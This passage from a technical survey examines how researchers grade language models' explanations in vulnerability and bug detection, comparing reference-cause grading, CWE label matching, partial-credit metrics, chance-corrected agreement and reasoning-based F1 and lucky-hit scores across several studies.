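Three of them had the same logic as the correct modules but contained an explicit delay, an instruction that makes the simulated output change a little after the input does. The test clock ticked so fast that the simulator compared the outputs before the delayed ones had changed. The other three differed only at the start of the simulation. One copied its input to its output, but the way it was written does nothing in Mahmud's simulator until the input first changes, so it gave the wrong output in 2 of 100 comparisons. For the other two, the reference module set its output to zero before the first tick of the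 clock, which the specification did not require.

The 12 models correctly accepted these six modules in 59 of 72 verdicts, which is why so few pairs produced half of all apparent misses. The six modules would also have distorted an audit of explanations, because a model that called one of them "buggy" could not have named a true fault in its logic.

Mahmud had removed other defective entries earlier. In 17, the specification contradicted the supposedly correct reference module, and in 11, that module failed its own test. All 12 models failed on one module in the final set because its specification also didn't match the reference. All 12 had also accepted the module that copies its input. When every model disagrees with a label, the label is worth checking first.

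Security researchers have fewer ways to catch such errors because a CVE entry often comes without a program that triggers the vulnerability. Mahmud, by contrast, could rerun a simulation and compare two modules.

### When the code contains a second fault

A reference cause describes one fault, but a vulnerable function may have others. If a model's explanation describes one of those instead, its verdict and explanation are both correct, but the explanation doesn't match the reference.

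The function enl_ipc_get, the site of CVE-2017-7875, shows how hard such cases can be to judge. It is the main example in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu et al., 2025). The function receives a message in pieces of up to 12 characters and joins them. It keeps the total length in a variable that cannot hold a number above 65,535. When a message grows longer than that, the count starts again near zero, the function reserves far too little memory, and the next piece of text overruns it. GPT-4o instead called the function vulnerable because it copies 12 characters from its input, msg_data, without checking that the input is that long.

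Li, Xu and colleagues count this explanation as wrong because msg_data is always long enough in practice. But the code that GPT-4o saw doesn't guarantee that, and with a different caller, the missing check would be a real vulnerability.

Researchers handle such answers differently. If a model describes a plausible vulnerability other than the documented one, Sun and Meng count its reasoning as inaccurate and the answer as a lucky hit. Lu and colleagues also require the documented cause. So do Li, Xu and colleagues, but they ignore any other faults the model lists because they cannot show that these are unreasonable. This is fairer to a model that finds two real faults, but it also rewards long lists, since a model that names ten possible weaknesses in every function will often include the documented one.

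*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) offers a way to keep the tolerance while penalizing long lists of findings. Its system reports several findings per function and gives the conditions under which each would be a vulnerability. Stating the conditions also suits the function that divides by a number from its caller. The evaluation measures the "overhead", the average number of findings that someone has to examine before confirming one known vulnerability. Reporting a second real fault therefore no longer makes an answer wrong, though it increases the overhead.

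How often strict grading rejects a true explanation is unclear. The closest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who found 14 soundly reasoned false alarms in 400 answers, and not all 14 reported another fault. This suggests that the effect is small, but it is weak evidence about vulnerable code, where lucky hits occur. Checking each claim against the code, as Hu and colleagues do, could distinguish real second faults from imaginary ones. Until somebody separates the two, a published share of lucky hits includes some true explanations.

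### When the cause is not in the code shown

The reference cause can also be correct but impossible to work out from what the model sees. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* gives the example of CVE-2018-5814, a vulnerability in a Linux driver. The fix makes one function check that a lock's owner exists before releasing the lock. Nothing in the function suggests that the owner could be missing. The owner is missing only when other parts of the driver call the function after certain errors.

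In other cases, the function itself contains more evidence of the flaw. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) describes pj_scan_get_char, a function in the communications library PJSIP, which reads the next character of a text without checking whether the text has ended (CVE-2022-21723). A reader can see from the function that the check is missing, but has to look up a type definition and a caller to know whether it is needed.

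Li, Xu and colleagues argue that missing context of this kind has made language models look worse than they are. They dispute three common conclusions from earlier tests: that models detect vulnerabilities no better than chance, that they cannot tell a fixed function from the original, and that larger models are hardly better than small ones.

The corrected version of enl_ipc_get, in which the developers gave the length variable a type that can hold much larger numbers, illustrates the argument. GPT-4o saw only this function and called it vulnerable, saying that it requests more memory through erealloc without checking whether the request succeeded. If erealloc failed and returned a null pointer, the program would lose the text it had already collected. That criticism would be fair for the standard function, realloc. But erealloc is the project's own version, and it ends the program if there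 is no memory left, so it never returns a null pointer. A human expert who saw only the corrected function could have made the same mistake, and the test would still have recorded it as a false alarm.

To remove this disadvantage, Li, Xu and colleagues built CORRECT, a dataset of 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and corrected functions from 364 projects. Each pair comes with the relevant functions that the code calls, down to two layers, and with type definitions and global variables. This added code averages about 13,000 tokens, compared with about 1,600 for the function itself. They tested 13 models current in early 2025 on 400 of the pairs. GPT-4o graded the explanations using the CVE description, the category, the commit message and the diff.

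Without the added code, and with only the verdicts scored, most models were 50% to 55% accurate. In the full CORRECT procedure, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67%, which corresponds to a net pair score of 34 points. It handled both versions correctly in 37% of pairs. Random verdicts would be right on both versions in at most 25% of pairs, and they would not come with a correct explanation. Larger models did clearly better than smaller ones, a difference that had been hard to see before.

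The full procedure changes the scoring as well as the context, so the improvement does not come from context alone. In the ordinary test, any "vulnerable" verdict on a corrected function is a false alarm. In CORRECT, it is a false alarm only if the explanation describes the documented vulnerability as still present. If the explanation cites a different problem, the strict version of the procedure prompts the model to disregard that problem and look again, up to four times, while the lenient version counts the answer as correct. This scoring is a reasonable response to the erealloc problem, but it makes the precision of nearly 80% hard to compare with the 50% to 55% of the ordinary test.

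In the prompt, Li, Xu and colleagues also describe the true category of the fault, mark the lines that could be involved and tell the models to concentrate on them. These hints help the models considerably, but a developer checking new code wouldn't have them. The researchers could prepare them only because they already knew where the vulnerability was.

Even so, no model correctly identified the documented vulnerability in more than about half of the vulnerable functions. DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 47%, judging from the published figures. It got 37% of pairs right, and in roughly another 10% it identified the vulnerability but also reported it in the fixed version. Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is finding the vulnerability, and that missing context had mostly caused false alarms.

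Their manual analysis of false alarms supports the same conclusion. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a model not trained for extended reasoning, on corrected functions where only one of the two models was wrong. V3 overlooked the fix entirely in 6 of its 16 errors, but R1 did so in only 2 of its 21. In the other errors, the models noticed the fix but wrongly decided that it was not enough.

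### Wrong reasons that remain with context

Wrong explanations remain common even when models receive more context, which suggests that missing context is not the main reason for them. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, every model received the callers, called functions, type definitions and global variables. With a plain prompt, 34.6% of the correct verdicts still rested on wrong reasoning. When the prompt also named the CWE category, the share fell to 26.1%. Sun and Meng let their models search the whole project, and 32% to 55% of the correct "vulnerable" verdicts were still right only by luck, depending on the model.

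The models under test may not have had enough information to find the reference causes. When two of Lu's co-authors confirmed GPT-5's diagnoses, they could read the patch and the developers' discussions, which the models could not. The perfect agreement on 100 cases is good evidence that the reference causes are right, but not that anyone could have found them from the code and context alone. Gao and colleagues list PrimeVul and ReposVul, two of the three datasets that Lu and colleagues merged, among those that do not filter out undecidable fixes, so some of the 114 test cases may have causes that no reader could infer. Giving experts exactly what the models received and asking them for the cause would test this directly.

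In the meantime, comparing models on the same input gives a partial answer. If one model names the documented cause by reading the code it received, rather than by remembering the CVE, then the code contained enough information, and missing information can't explain another model's failure on it. DeepSeek-R1 did better than most of the smaller models when given the same functions and context. Similarly, when the prompt named the category, the share of wrong reasons fell by about a quarter although the code stayed the same, so at least some of the causes that models had missed under the plain prompt could be found from that code.

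## Scoring explanations against fault categories

Writing out a reference cause takes expert time, but NVD has already labeled many published vulnerabilities with CWE numbers, which identify categories of fault. The easiest way to score an explanation is to decide which CWE number fits it and compare that with the number on record. If the model's output includes a CWE number, a short program can compare the two. If the output is only prose, a person or a model grader has to choose the number, or read the recorded label and judge whether the prose agrees with it.

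### How CWE arranges faults

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains CWE and released version 5.0 in October 2026. The list now has 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). They form a hierarchy with four levels of detail, called pillar, class, base and variant. These are the entries that matter for the memcached fault:

- CWE-664, improper control of resource lifetime (pillar)
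  - CWE-118, range error (class)
    - CWE-119, operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer (class)
      - CWE-125, out-of-bounds read (base)
        - CWE-126, buffer over-read (variant)
      - CWE-787, out-of-bounds write (base)
      - CWE-805, buffer access with incorrect length value (base)

MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* asks people who label vulnerabilities to identify the weakness, not its impact, and to use base or variant entries whenever possible. MITRE discourages using CWE-119 for real vulnerabilities. It also warns in *CWE-119* that "buffer overflow" is ambiguous, because some people mean only a write past the end of a buffer, while others mean any read or write outside it. If a model's explanation mentions only a "buffer overflow", one grader could choose CWE-787 and another CWE-119.

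Even the memcached fault has more than one defensible label. NVD chose CWE-125, out-of-bounds read. But MITRE's *CWE-125* notes that such a read typically results from an earlier mistake, such as a wrongly modified index. In memcached, that mistake was the limit passed to strncpy, which CWE-805 describes well. CWE-126 is also accurate, and is more specific than CWE-125.

Labels in datasets can also be wrong or out of date. *Calibration Without Comprehension* searched popular training datasets for the Linux kernel vulnerabilities in its own benchmark and found that about 31% of the overlapping vulnerabilities were labeled with the wrong CWE in those datasets. Of the 314 older vulnerabilities in the benchmark, 38 had labels that MITRE now prohibits.

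### Exact matches and partial credit

Requiring an exact match correctly rejects Claude's explanation of get_conn_text, which describes CWE-787 instead of CWE-125. But an explanation labelled CWE-126 or CWE-805 would also fail, even if it described the strncpy fault accurately.

Some researchers therefore accept related entries. *Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment* (2024) also counts a child of the true entry as correct. *From SFT to RL* (2026) accepts the true entry and any entry directly above or below it. If the true entry is use-after-free (CWE-416), its parent CWE-825 counts as correct, but CWE-119, one level further up, does not. *Calibration Without Comprehension* also reports a much looser measure, the share of answers that fall under the right pillar.

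Other scores use distance, the number of parent-child steps between two entries. CWE-125 and CWE-787 are two steps apart because both are children of CWE-119. The *Shortest Path* score in CWE-CVE Benchmark is 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance, so a sibling gets a third of a point.

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction*, also take the direction of the error into account. Their metric, ALPHA, is a penalty, so lower is better:

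penalty = distance × direction factor

The factor is 2.0 if the answer is too general (an ancestor of the true entry) and 1.8 if it lies on another branch. If the answer is too specific, the factor is between 1.1 and 1.8, depending on how many levels lie below the true entry. An answer outside the hierarchy, such as an invented number, receives a penalty of 17.5.

The table applies these rules to four possible answers for get_conn_text, with CWE-125 as the true label.

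| Rule | CWE-787 (write) | CWE-119 (parent) | CWE-126 (over-read) | CWE-805 (wrong length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| True entry or its child | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
| True entry, its parent or its child | wrong | correct | correct | wrong |
| Same pillar | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 1/(1 + distance) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
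| ALPHA penalty | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 to 1.8 | 3.6 |

Every rule gives CWE-787 and CWE-805 the same score, even though CWE-805 describes the mistake the developers fixed and CWE-787 points to the harmless sprintf call.

Adnan and Kuhn argue that an answer on another branch may still have some diagnostic value if the two weaknesses share a parent. That is reasonable for a company that only wants to know whether most of its software's faults are memory errors, but much less convincing for repairs, where the developer needs to know which call to change.

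Partial credit can be much higher than a third of a point. CWE-CVE Benchmark proposes set augmentation for vulnerabilities with several correct labels. The usual form of this method adds all the ancestors of each label to both the true and the predicted sets, then calculates precision and recall on the enlarged sets. CWE-125 becomes {125, 119, 118, 664} and CWE-787 becomes {787, 119, 118, 664}. Three of the four entries match, so Claude's wrong diagnosis would have an F1 of 75%.

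Accepting several labels would help with CWE-805, as long as somebody lists it in advance, but doing so can also give credit to vague answers. While preparing its annual ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses, MITRE (2025) found that one large supplier of CVE records often listed a correct specific CWE entry together with its parent. MITRE removed the parents because they distorted the ranking. If a benchmark kept them, an explanation that named only the parent would count as an exact match.

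### What partial credit encourages

Suppose a model can correctly place a fault under CWE-119 and has a probability p of picking the right entry from the level below. A specific guess has an expected ALPHA penalty of 3.6 × (1 − p), while answering CWE-119 always incurs a penalty of 2.0. The vague answer therefore scores better when p is below 44%. With the score 1/(1 + d), it scores better when p is below 25%. If the parent counts as fully correct, the vague answer never scores worse, and CWE-119 counts as correct for all ten entries directly below it.

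This matters most when researchers train models on the score. *From SFT to RL* uses its matching rule as a training reward, and *From Evaluation to Optimisation* (2026) uses the ALPHA penalty. A model trained this way could learn to answer with the entries that MITRE discourages.

An average penalty also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a model makes. An average of 1.8 could mean that half of the answers were exact and half were siblings of the true entry, or that 90% named the parent and 10% were exact. On one of Adnan and Kuhn's two datasets, the best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had a total penalty of 575 on 342 Python functions, or about 1.7 per function. CodeQL, a conventional analysis tool, averaged almost 17.5, mainly because it often reported nothing. The penalty doesn't distinguish between reporting nothing and inventing a CWE number.

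*Calibration Without Comprehension* avoids some of this by reporting distance and direction separately. It gives the shares of answers that were exact, too general, too specific or on another branch, which shows whether a model was vague or wrong.

Distance also depends on which of CWE's several hierarchies one uses. Claude's complaint about sprintf would also fit CWE-120, the "classic buffer overflow". In the research view, MITRE's *CWE-787* lists CWE-120 as a child of CWE-787, which puts it three steps from CWE-125. In a simplified view for published vulnerabilities, CWE-120 is a child of CWE-119, which puts it two steps from CWE-125.

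Some evidence also suggests that models' wrong answers do not tend to be close to the correct category. *On the Effectiveness of Instruction-Tuning Local LLMs for Identifying Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) counted GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors by the distance between the chosen and correct categories, and found no meaningful correlation between distance and number of errors. If partial understanding caused most of the errors, the models should have confused neighbouring categories more often than distant ones. Both models are long out of date, so current ones may behave differently.

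CWE 5.0 could support a more precise rule. It records the "dimensions" of a weakness, which for CWE-125 are the behaviour (read), the resource (memory buffer) and the property (out-of-bounds). The copy of *CWE-787* in GCVE, another vulnerability database, lists the same resource and property but gives the behaviour as write. A grader who required the behaviour to match would reject Claude's explanation, but only because Claude happened to blame a write.

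### The right label for the wrong line

Suppose instead that a model had said strncpy may leave addr_text without a terminating character, so the later sprintf call reads past the end of addr_text. This describes an out-of-bounds read, so the explanation would get full marks under every rule in the table. But the documented over-read happens earlier, while strncpy is reading the path. A developer who followed the explanation would add a terminating character to addr_text and leave the wrong limit in place.

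Label matching can accept wrong explanations as well as reject right ones. Changing the partial credit can't fix the first problem, because a wrong explanation with the correct label has a label distance of zero. To catch the error, a grader would need a written cause that identifies the faulty operation. The share of matching labels can therefore be higher or lower than the share of explanations that name the true cause.

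### Six bug types and their symptoms

Labels can also come from outside CWE. Jin and Chen, in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used just six types for ordinary programming errors: missing logic, excess logic, and misuse of an operator, a variable, a value or a function. They also labelled the symptom someone would notice when running the program, such as incorrect output, a runtime error or a program that never stops.

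The functions came from three public collections of small Python tasks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each of the more than 700 tasks has a written requirement, a correct solution and a buggy one. For HumanEval, Jin and Chen used an existing set of buggy solutions labelled by type and symptom. For MBPP, they joined existing buggy fragments to the rest of the correct solution. They labelled the QuixBugs faults themselves.

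Five models, none of them current, judged whether each solution met its requirement. One prompt required only a verdict, another required a verdict and an explanation, and the "full" prompt also required the models to explain and repair any code they rejected.

Jin and Chen first checked whether each model's explanations agreed with its verdicts. GPT-4o labelled each verdict and explanation as consistent, contradictory or unclear, without judging the code. It found 61 contradictions for GPT-4o itself, 98 for Llama 3.1 8B, 147 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 158 for Mistral Small 3.1. Each model gave roughly 2,800 answers to the two prompts that asked for explanations, so the rates were about 2% to 6%.

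The models contradicted themselves in different ways. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, it rejected code that its explanation described as correct. In 88% of Gemini's, it accepted code and then described a defect in it. Some of Gemini's cases may be less serious than they look, since a reviewer can reasonably accept a function while mentioning a possible weakness.

The second check compared explanations of buggy code with the true labels. GPT-4o received the verdict, the explanation, the true bug type and the true symptom. It then chose "match", "mismatch", "not mentioned" or "unclear" for the type, and again for the symptom. Separating "mismatch" from "not mentioned" is useful because a wrong cause may send a developer to the wrong place, while a missing one leaves them to look for it. For get_conn_text, a grader given the label "out-of-bounds read" should call Claude's explanation a mismatch.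 A bare statement that the function is unsafe would be "not mentioned", and a remark about some buffer problem would probably be "unclear".

The table gives the share of matches under the full prompt, counting only buggy solutions that the model correctly rejected.

| Model | Type: HumanEval | Type: MBPP | Type: QuixBugs | Symptom: HumanEval | Symptom: MBPP | Symptom: QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
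| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 70.8% | 58.3% | 98.2% | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.0% | 75.2% | 57.9% | 97.5% | 93.3% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.0% | 67.2% | 38.2% | 98.7% | 95.8% | 91.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 52.2% | 41.7% | 96.8% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 50.0% | 65.7% | 58.3% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 95.8% |

When the verdict was correct, the explanation matched the symptom in 91% to 100% of cases but the bug type in only 38% to 75%. The QuixBugs figures are the least certain because that collection has only 40 programs.

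How often explanations matched the true fault varied widely with the type of bug. For missing logic, 81% matched. For excess logic, 55% were mismatches. For operator misuse, 47% matched, 46% were mismatches and 7% did not mention the type. Most failures were thus wrong diagnoses rather than omissions.

However, Jin and Chen's example of a mismatch suggests that some of these diagnoses were right. The function count_Digit should count the digits of a number, but its loop runs until the number becomes 12 instead of 0. The bug's true label is value misuse. The model identified this condition and explained that the loop should continue until the number reaches 0, which a developer could follow to fix the bug. But it then described the problem as missing logic, so GPT-4o recorded a mismatch.

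The six types overlap, since one can describe a loop that stops too early as having a wrong value or as missing some of its steps. Such cases lower the share of matches, while explanations that give the right type but the wrong line raise it. Jin and Chen measured neither effect, so their figures show how often explanations match the labels, but only roughly how often explanations identify the bug.

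### Correcting for chance agreement

The high symptom figures may be largely due to the labels. If most of the buggy functions return incorrect output, an explanation can match the symptom just by stating that the function gives the wrong result, which adds almost nothing to the verdict that the function is buggy.

One can correct for this by asking how much better the explanations did than a program that always gives the most common label:

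corrected agreement = (observed match − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the share of cases with the most common label. A result of 0 means that the explanations did no better than always choosing that label, and 1 means that they always matched. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, has the same form. Its baseline is the agreement expected if the two raters assigned labels independently, each at their usual rates.

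Jin and Chen do not report the label frequencies, so the baselines below are assumptions. The table uses two of their results to show how much the baseline matters.

| | GPT-4o on HumanEval | Claude 4.5 Sonnet on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Observed symptom match | 98.2% | 93.3% |
| Corrected, if 80% of bugs share a symptom | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Corrected, if 90% share a symptom | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Corrected, if 95% share a symptom | 0.64 | below 0 |
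| Observed type match | 59.1% | 75.2% |
| Corrected, if 30% of bugs share a type | 0.42 | 0.65 |

If 90% of the MBPP bugs produce incorrect output, Claude's explanations identified the bug type considerably better than the symptom, which reverses the order of the raw scores. GPT-4o's results on HumanEval are harder to explain this way, because the symptom score stays higher unless about 97% of the bugs share a symptom. Jin and Chen have released their data, so anyone could replace these assumed frequencies with the real ones.

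The same problem affects CWE labels. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, 62 of the 103 kernel vulnerabilities from 2025 fall under the pillar CWE-664. A program that always answered "CWE-664" would name the right pillar 60% of the time. The paper therefore also calculates accuracy separately for each pillar and averages the results. The 2025 vulnerabilities fall under five pillars, so the same program would score 20% on that measure.

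### Reasons for rejecting correct code

When a model rejects a correct solution, there is no true fault with which to compare its explanation. Jin and Chen instead sorted 4,190 of these explanations by the main reason the model gave:

| Reason given | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 2,018 | 48.2% |
| Requirement that the task does not contain | 589 | 14.1% |
| Boundary error, such as counting one step too far | 553 | 13.2% |
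| Misreading of the requirement | 492 | 11.7% |
| All others | 538 | 12.8% |

The remaining reasons include complaints about style, speed and rounding, and runtime errors that would not occur. So models usually rejected correct code for supposedly incorrect behavior, and rarely for how it was written. Mahmud's hardware reviewers also invented requirements, so that mistake is not limited to Python.

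The largest category, "logic error", is also the least informative. Jin and Chen use it for broad claims that an algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often without a testable example. The 48% figure therefore describes what the models wrote but does little to explain why they were wrong. Logic error was the most common reason for all five models, ranging from 220 cases for Gemini to 527 for Llama, though the difference is partly due to Gemini rejecting far fewer correct solutions.

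Some of these rejections may be defensible. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a requirement can allow more than one reading and that the "correct" solution follows only one of them. A rejection based on another reading would be categorized under misread or added requirements.

### Naming a use-after-free

Choosing the right label is much harder when the list has hundreds of entries and the code comes from real projects. Hu and colleagues tested four models on 64 use-after-free pairs from the SVEN dataset, and two security experts read the answers. The models gave verdicts that were 46% to 60% accurate, but named the correct CWE for only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions.

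These percentages have different denominators because accuracy covers both versions and the CWE figure covers only the vulnerable ones. The published false positive rates make it possible to estimate how many vulnerable functions each model flagged, and so how often a correct "vulnerable" verdict came with the correct CWE. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded figures.

| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | Correct CWE | Vulnerable functions flagged | Correct CWE when flagged |
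|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 49% | 16% | about 69% | about 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 13% | about 56% | about 23% |
| Sonnet-5 | 59% | 46% | 13% | about 64% | about 20% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 74% | 3% | about 66% | about 5% |

Even on this basis, 5% to 23% is far below the 38% to 75% that Jin and Chen found for bug types, although three of Hu and colleagues' models are much newer. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Jin and Chen's grader only had to decide whether an explanation fitted one of six broad types, and it saw the true type before answering. Their functions were also short and came with a description of what they should do.

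The figures for use-after-free may also be low partly because some correct explanations were marked wrong. A use-after-free often results from an earlier mistake, such as faulty reference counting, and CWE has separate entries for many such mistakes. If the experts accepted only CWE-416, a model that identified the earlier mistake and gave its CWE number would have been marked wrong. Other models probably described a fault that wasn't there, and the CWE number alone isn't enough to tell the two groups apart.

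## Joining verdict and reason in one score, and what the scores show

A grader who has a written description of the true cause can tell a missed fault from a misnamed one, but someone must still decide how a wrong explanation affects the score of a correct verdict. Lu and colleagues count such an answer as a missed vulnerability. Sun and Meng leave the verdict scores unchanged and separately report how often a correct verdict came with a wrong explanation. The resulting percentages have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable.

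### Six outcomes instead of four

Lu and colleagues record three things about each answer: whether the code is vulnerable or corrected, what the verdict is, and whether the explanation matches the reference. This gives six outcomes, which they sort back into the usual four cells:

| Code | Verdict | Explanation | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | vulnerable | matches | true positive |
| Vulnerable | vulnerable | does not match | false negative |
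| Vulnerable | safe | ignored | false negative |
| Corrected | safe | ignored | true negative |
| Corrected | vulnerable | does not match | false positive |
| Corrected | vulnerable | matches | true negative |

They then calculate accuracy, precision, recall and F1 as usual and call the results reasoning accuracy, reasoning precision and so on.

The invented model from earlier flagged 60 of 100 vulnerable functions and 20 of 100 safe ones. If 20 of its 60 correct alarms name the wrong cause, its recall falls from 60% to 40%, its precision from 75% to 67%, and its F1 from 67% to 50%.

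Under this scheme, over-flagging alone no longer produces a good F1. A program that prints "vulnerable" for all 200 functions drops from 67% to zero because it explains nothing. A model that flags everything and finds the true cause in 50 of the 100 vulnerable functions gets a reasoning F1 of 40%. It would get 67% if it found the same 50 causes and flagged nothing else.

However, the score requires a correct explanation only for a "vulnerable" verdict on vulnerable code, not for a "safe" verdict on corrected code. Suppose a model called the corrected version of get_conn_text safe and gave as its reason that strncpy can never cause an over-read. That reason is false, and the same reasoning would lead the model to miss the bug in the original version, but the answer would still count as fully correct.

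This leniency is practical because a corrected function lacks the documented fault that an explanation of a vulnerable function can name, and there are many true ways to explain why code is safe. But it gives a program that calls everything safe a reasoning accuracy of 50%. The same program has a reasoning F1 of zero because it has no true positives, so F1 is the more useful of the two figures.

An alarm about another fault also counts as a miss on vulnerable code, but on corrected code Lu and colleagues accept an alarm that raises a different concern or analyses the fix accurately. An earlier version of the paper requires only that the explanation leave out the repaired vulnerability or recognise the fix. Read literally, this rule would credit Claude's false complaint about sprintf if a model made it about the corrected function. The cases the rule was meant for seem rare, with only 14 in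 the hand-checked sample of 400.

Reasoning precision is also easy to misread, because it leaves out lucky hits, which count as neither true positives nor false positives. Of the invented model's 80 alarms, 40, or 50%, would lead a developer to the documented fault, but its reasoning precision is 67% because the denominator excludes the 20 lucky hits. For the same reason, wrongly explaining a vulnerable function lowers a model's score no more than calling the function safe.

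### The lucky hit rate

Sun and Meng add a single figure to the ordinary scores:

lucky hit rate = true positives with an inaccurate explanation / all true positives

With the DREA system, DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 80 of the 100 vulnerable Python functions, a recall of 80%. The model grader accepted 36 of the 80 explanations. The other 44 detections were lucky hits, so the lucky-hit rate is 44/80, or 55%. Only 36% of the vulnerable functions received both the right verdict and the right reason.

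The table gives the counts for all three models, with and without DREA. The last column shows the result of applying Lu and colleagues' scheme to these counts, with every alarm about a corrected function treated as false.

| Model and setting | Flagged, of 100 vulnerable | Rightly explained | Lucky hit rate | F1 of verdicts | Reasoning F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, function only | 39 | 23 | 41% | 46% | 30% |
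| DeepSeek-V3.2, DREA | 80 | 36 | 55% | 71% | 40% |
| GLM-4.7, function only | 54 | 29 | 46% | 55% | 34% |
| GLM-4.7, DREA | 59 | 32 | 46% | 60% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2, function only | 42 | 31 | 26% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2, DREA | 53 | 36 | 32% | 59% | 44% |

Scoring the reasons changes which system looks best. With DREA, DeepSeek-V3.2 leads GPT-5.2 by 12 points on ordinary F1 but trails it by 4 on reasoning F1. Both correctly explained 36 vulnerabilities, but DeepSeek-V3.2 raised 125 alarms, including those about corrected functions, while GPT-5.2 raised 81.

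The lucky hit rate can mislead on its own. GPT-5.2 without DREA has the lowest rate in the table, yet it explained fewer vulnerabilities correctly than DeepSeek-V3.2 with DREA, which has the highest rate. A model could lower its rate further by flagging only the most obvious cases.

DREA raised the lucky hit rate of two models and left GLM-4.7's almost unchanged. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it added 41 detections but only 13 correct explanations. Sun and Meng call this a composition effect, because the additional vulnerabilities DREA finds tend to be harder to explain.

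That may be right, but DeepSeek-V3.2 also flagged 13 more corrected functions. A model that flags more functions will catch some vulnerable ones for unrelated reasons. The paired results fit this explanation too. In each of the six settings, the number of lucky hits is fairly close to the number of pairs in which the model flagged both versions:

| Model and setting | Lucky hits | Pairs with both versions flagged |
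|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, function only | 16 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, DREA | 44 | 38 |
| GLM-4.7, function only | 25 | 28 |
| GLM-4.7, DREA | 27 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2, function only | 11 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2, DREA | 17 | 23 |

If a model gives the same reason for flagging both the vulnerable and the fixed version of a function, that reason is probably unrelated to the vulnerability, unless the model overlooked the fix. Many lucky hits could therefore be functions that the model would have flagged even without the vulnerability. The counts alone can't confirm this, since they don't show whether the lucky hits come from pairs in which the model flagged both versions.

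The scores confirm that a model can judge a pair correctly for the wrong reason. DeepSeek-V3.2 with DREA judged 42 pairs correctly but gave only 36 correct explanations in total, so it had no correct explanation for at least 6 of those pairs.

### Three in ten correct verdicts, from models close to chance

Lu and colleagues report their main result as a share of all correct verdicts. These are the counts behind it:

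| Prompt | Answers | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | Correct verdicts with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2,280 | 1,172 | 51.4% | 406 (34.6%) |
| Names the CWE category | 2,280 | 1,222 | 53.6% | 319 (26.1%) |
| Both | 4,560 | 2,394 | 52.5% | 725 (30.3%) |

An earlier version of the paper put the overall share at 36.4%.

The accuracy column follows from the published counts and affects how to interpret the 30.3%. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The net pair score, which is recall minus the false positive rate, is about 3 points with the plain prompt and 7 with the category. Together, the ten models could barely tell a vulnerable function from its corrected version, so many of their correct verdicts were correct by chance.

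The verdicts were poor overall, yet 70% of the correct ones came with an acceptable explanation. One possible reason is that a model can describe the documented fault accurately in the vulnerable version and then report the same fault in the corrected one. DeepSeek-R1 did this in roughly a tenth of the pairs in the CORRECT dataset.

The rates may also differ because they use different denominators. The 2,394 correct verdicts in the experiments by Lu and colleagues include "safe" verdicts on corrected functions, which have no fault to misidentify, while Sun and Meng count only correct "vulnerable" verdicts. If most of the 725 wrong explanations belong to "vulnerable" verdicts, the lucky hit rate among those verdicts is well above 30.3%.

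The F1 scores avoid this difficulty. The best models reached a detection F1 of about 60% to 65%, slightly below the 66.7% that a program would get by flagging everything. Their reasoning F1 was only about 29% to 50%. This range is close to the 30% to 44% calculated above from the counts of Sun and Meng, although the two teams used different programming languages (C and C++ in one case, Python in the other), models and graders. The agreement is only approximate, because Lu and colleagues don't penalize some alarms about corrected code.

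The earlier version of their paper names some of the models. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 fell from over 60% on detection to under 50% on reasoning. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell below 10%. The earlier version also includes a stricter paired score, which removes the leniency towards "safe" verdicts by requiring the model to explain the fault in the vulnerable version and give a valid reason why the corrected version is safe. Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 did both in fewer than 30% of pairs.

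Coding agents did much better in a small exploratory test. Claude Code and Codex, which search the project's code themselves, reached a reasoning F1 of 78% and 81%, respectively. Lu and colleagues describe this test in only a few sentences, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the agents' searches and how much from newer models.

### An early measurement with a generous denominator

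In 2023, Ullah and colleagues measured reasons as well as verdicts with a test framework called SecLLMHolmes. It contains 228 pieces of code: 48 short handwritten programs, 30 taken from real projects, and 150 altered versions of the handwritten programs. Each piece has a reference reason of about 100 words. Three security experts wrote the first 48 reasons and discussed them until they agreed. One of the three then wrote the rest.

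GPT-4 reduced each model's answer to a yes or no and a short summary of its reason. The framework then tested whether the summary and the reference shared enough words and phrases, whether their numerical representations were similar enough, and whether GPT-4 classified them as agreeing. An explanation passed if it met two of the three tests.

The resulting score is the correct reasoning rate:

correct reasoning rate = correct answers with a correct reason / correct answers that give any reason

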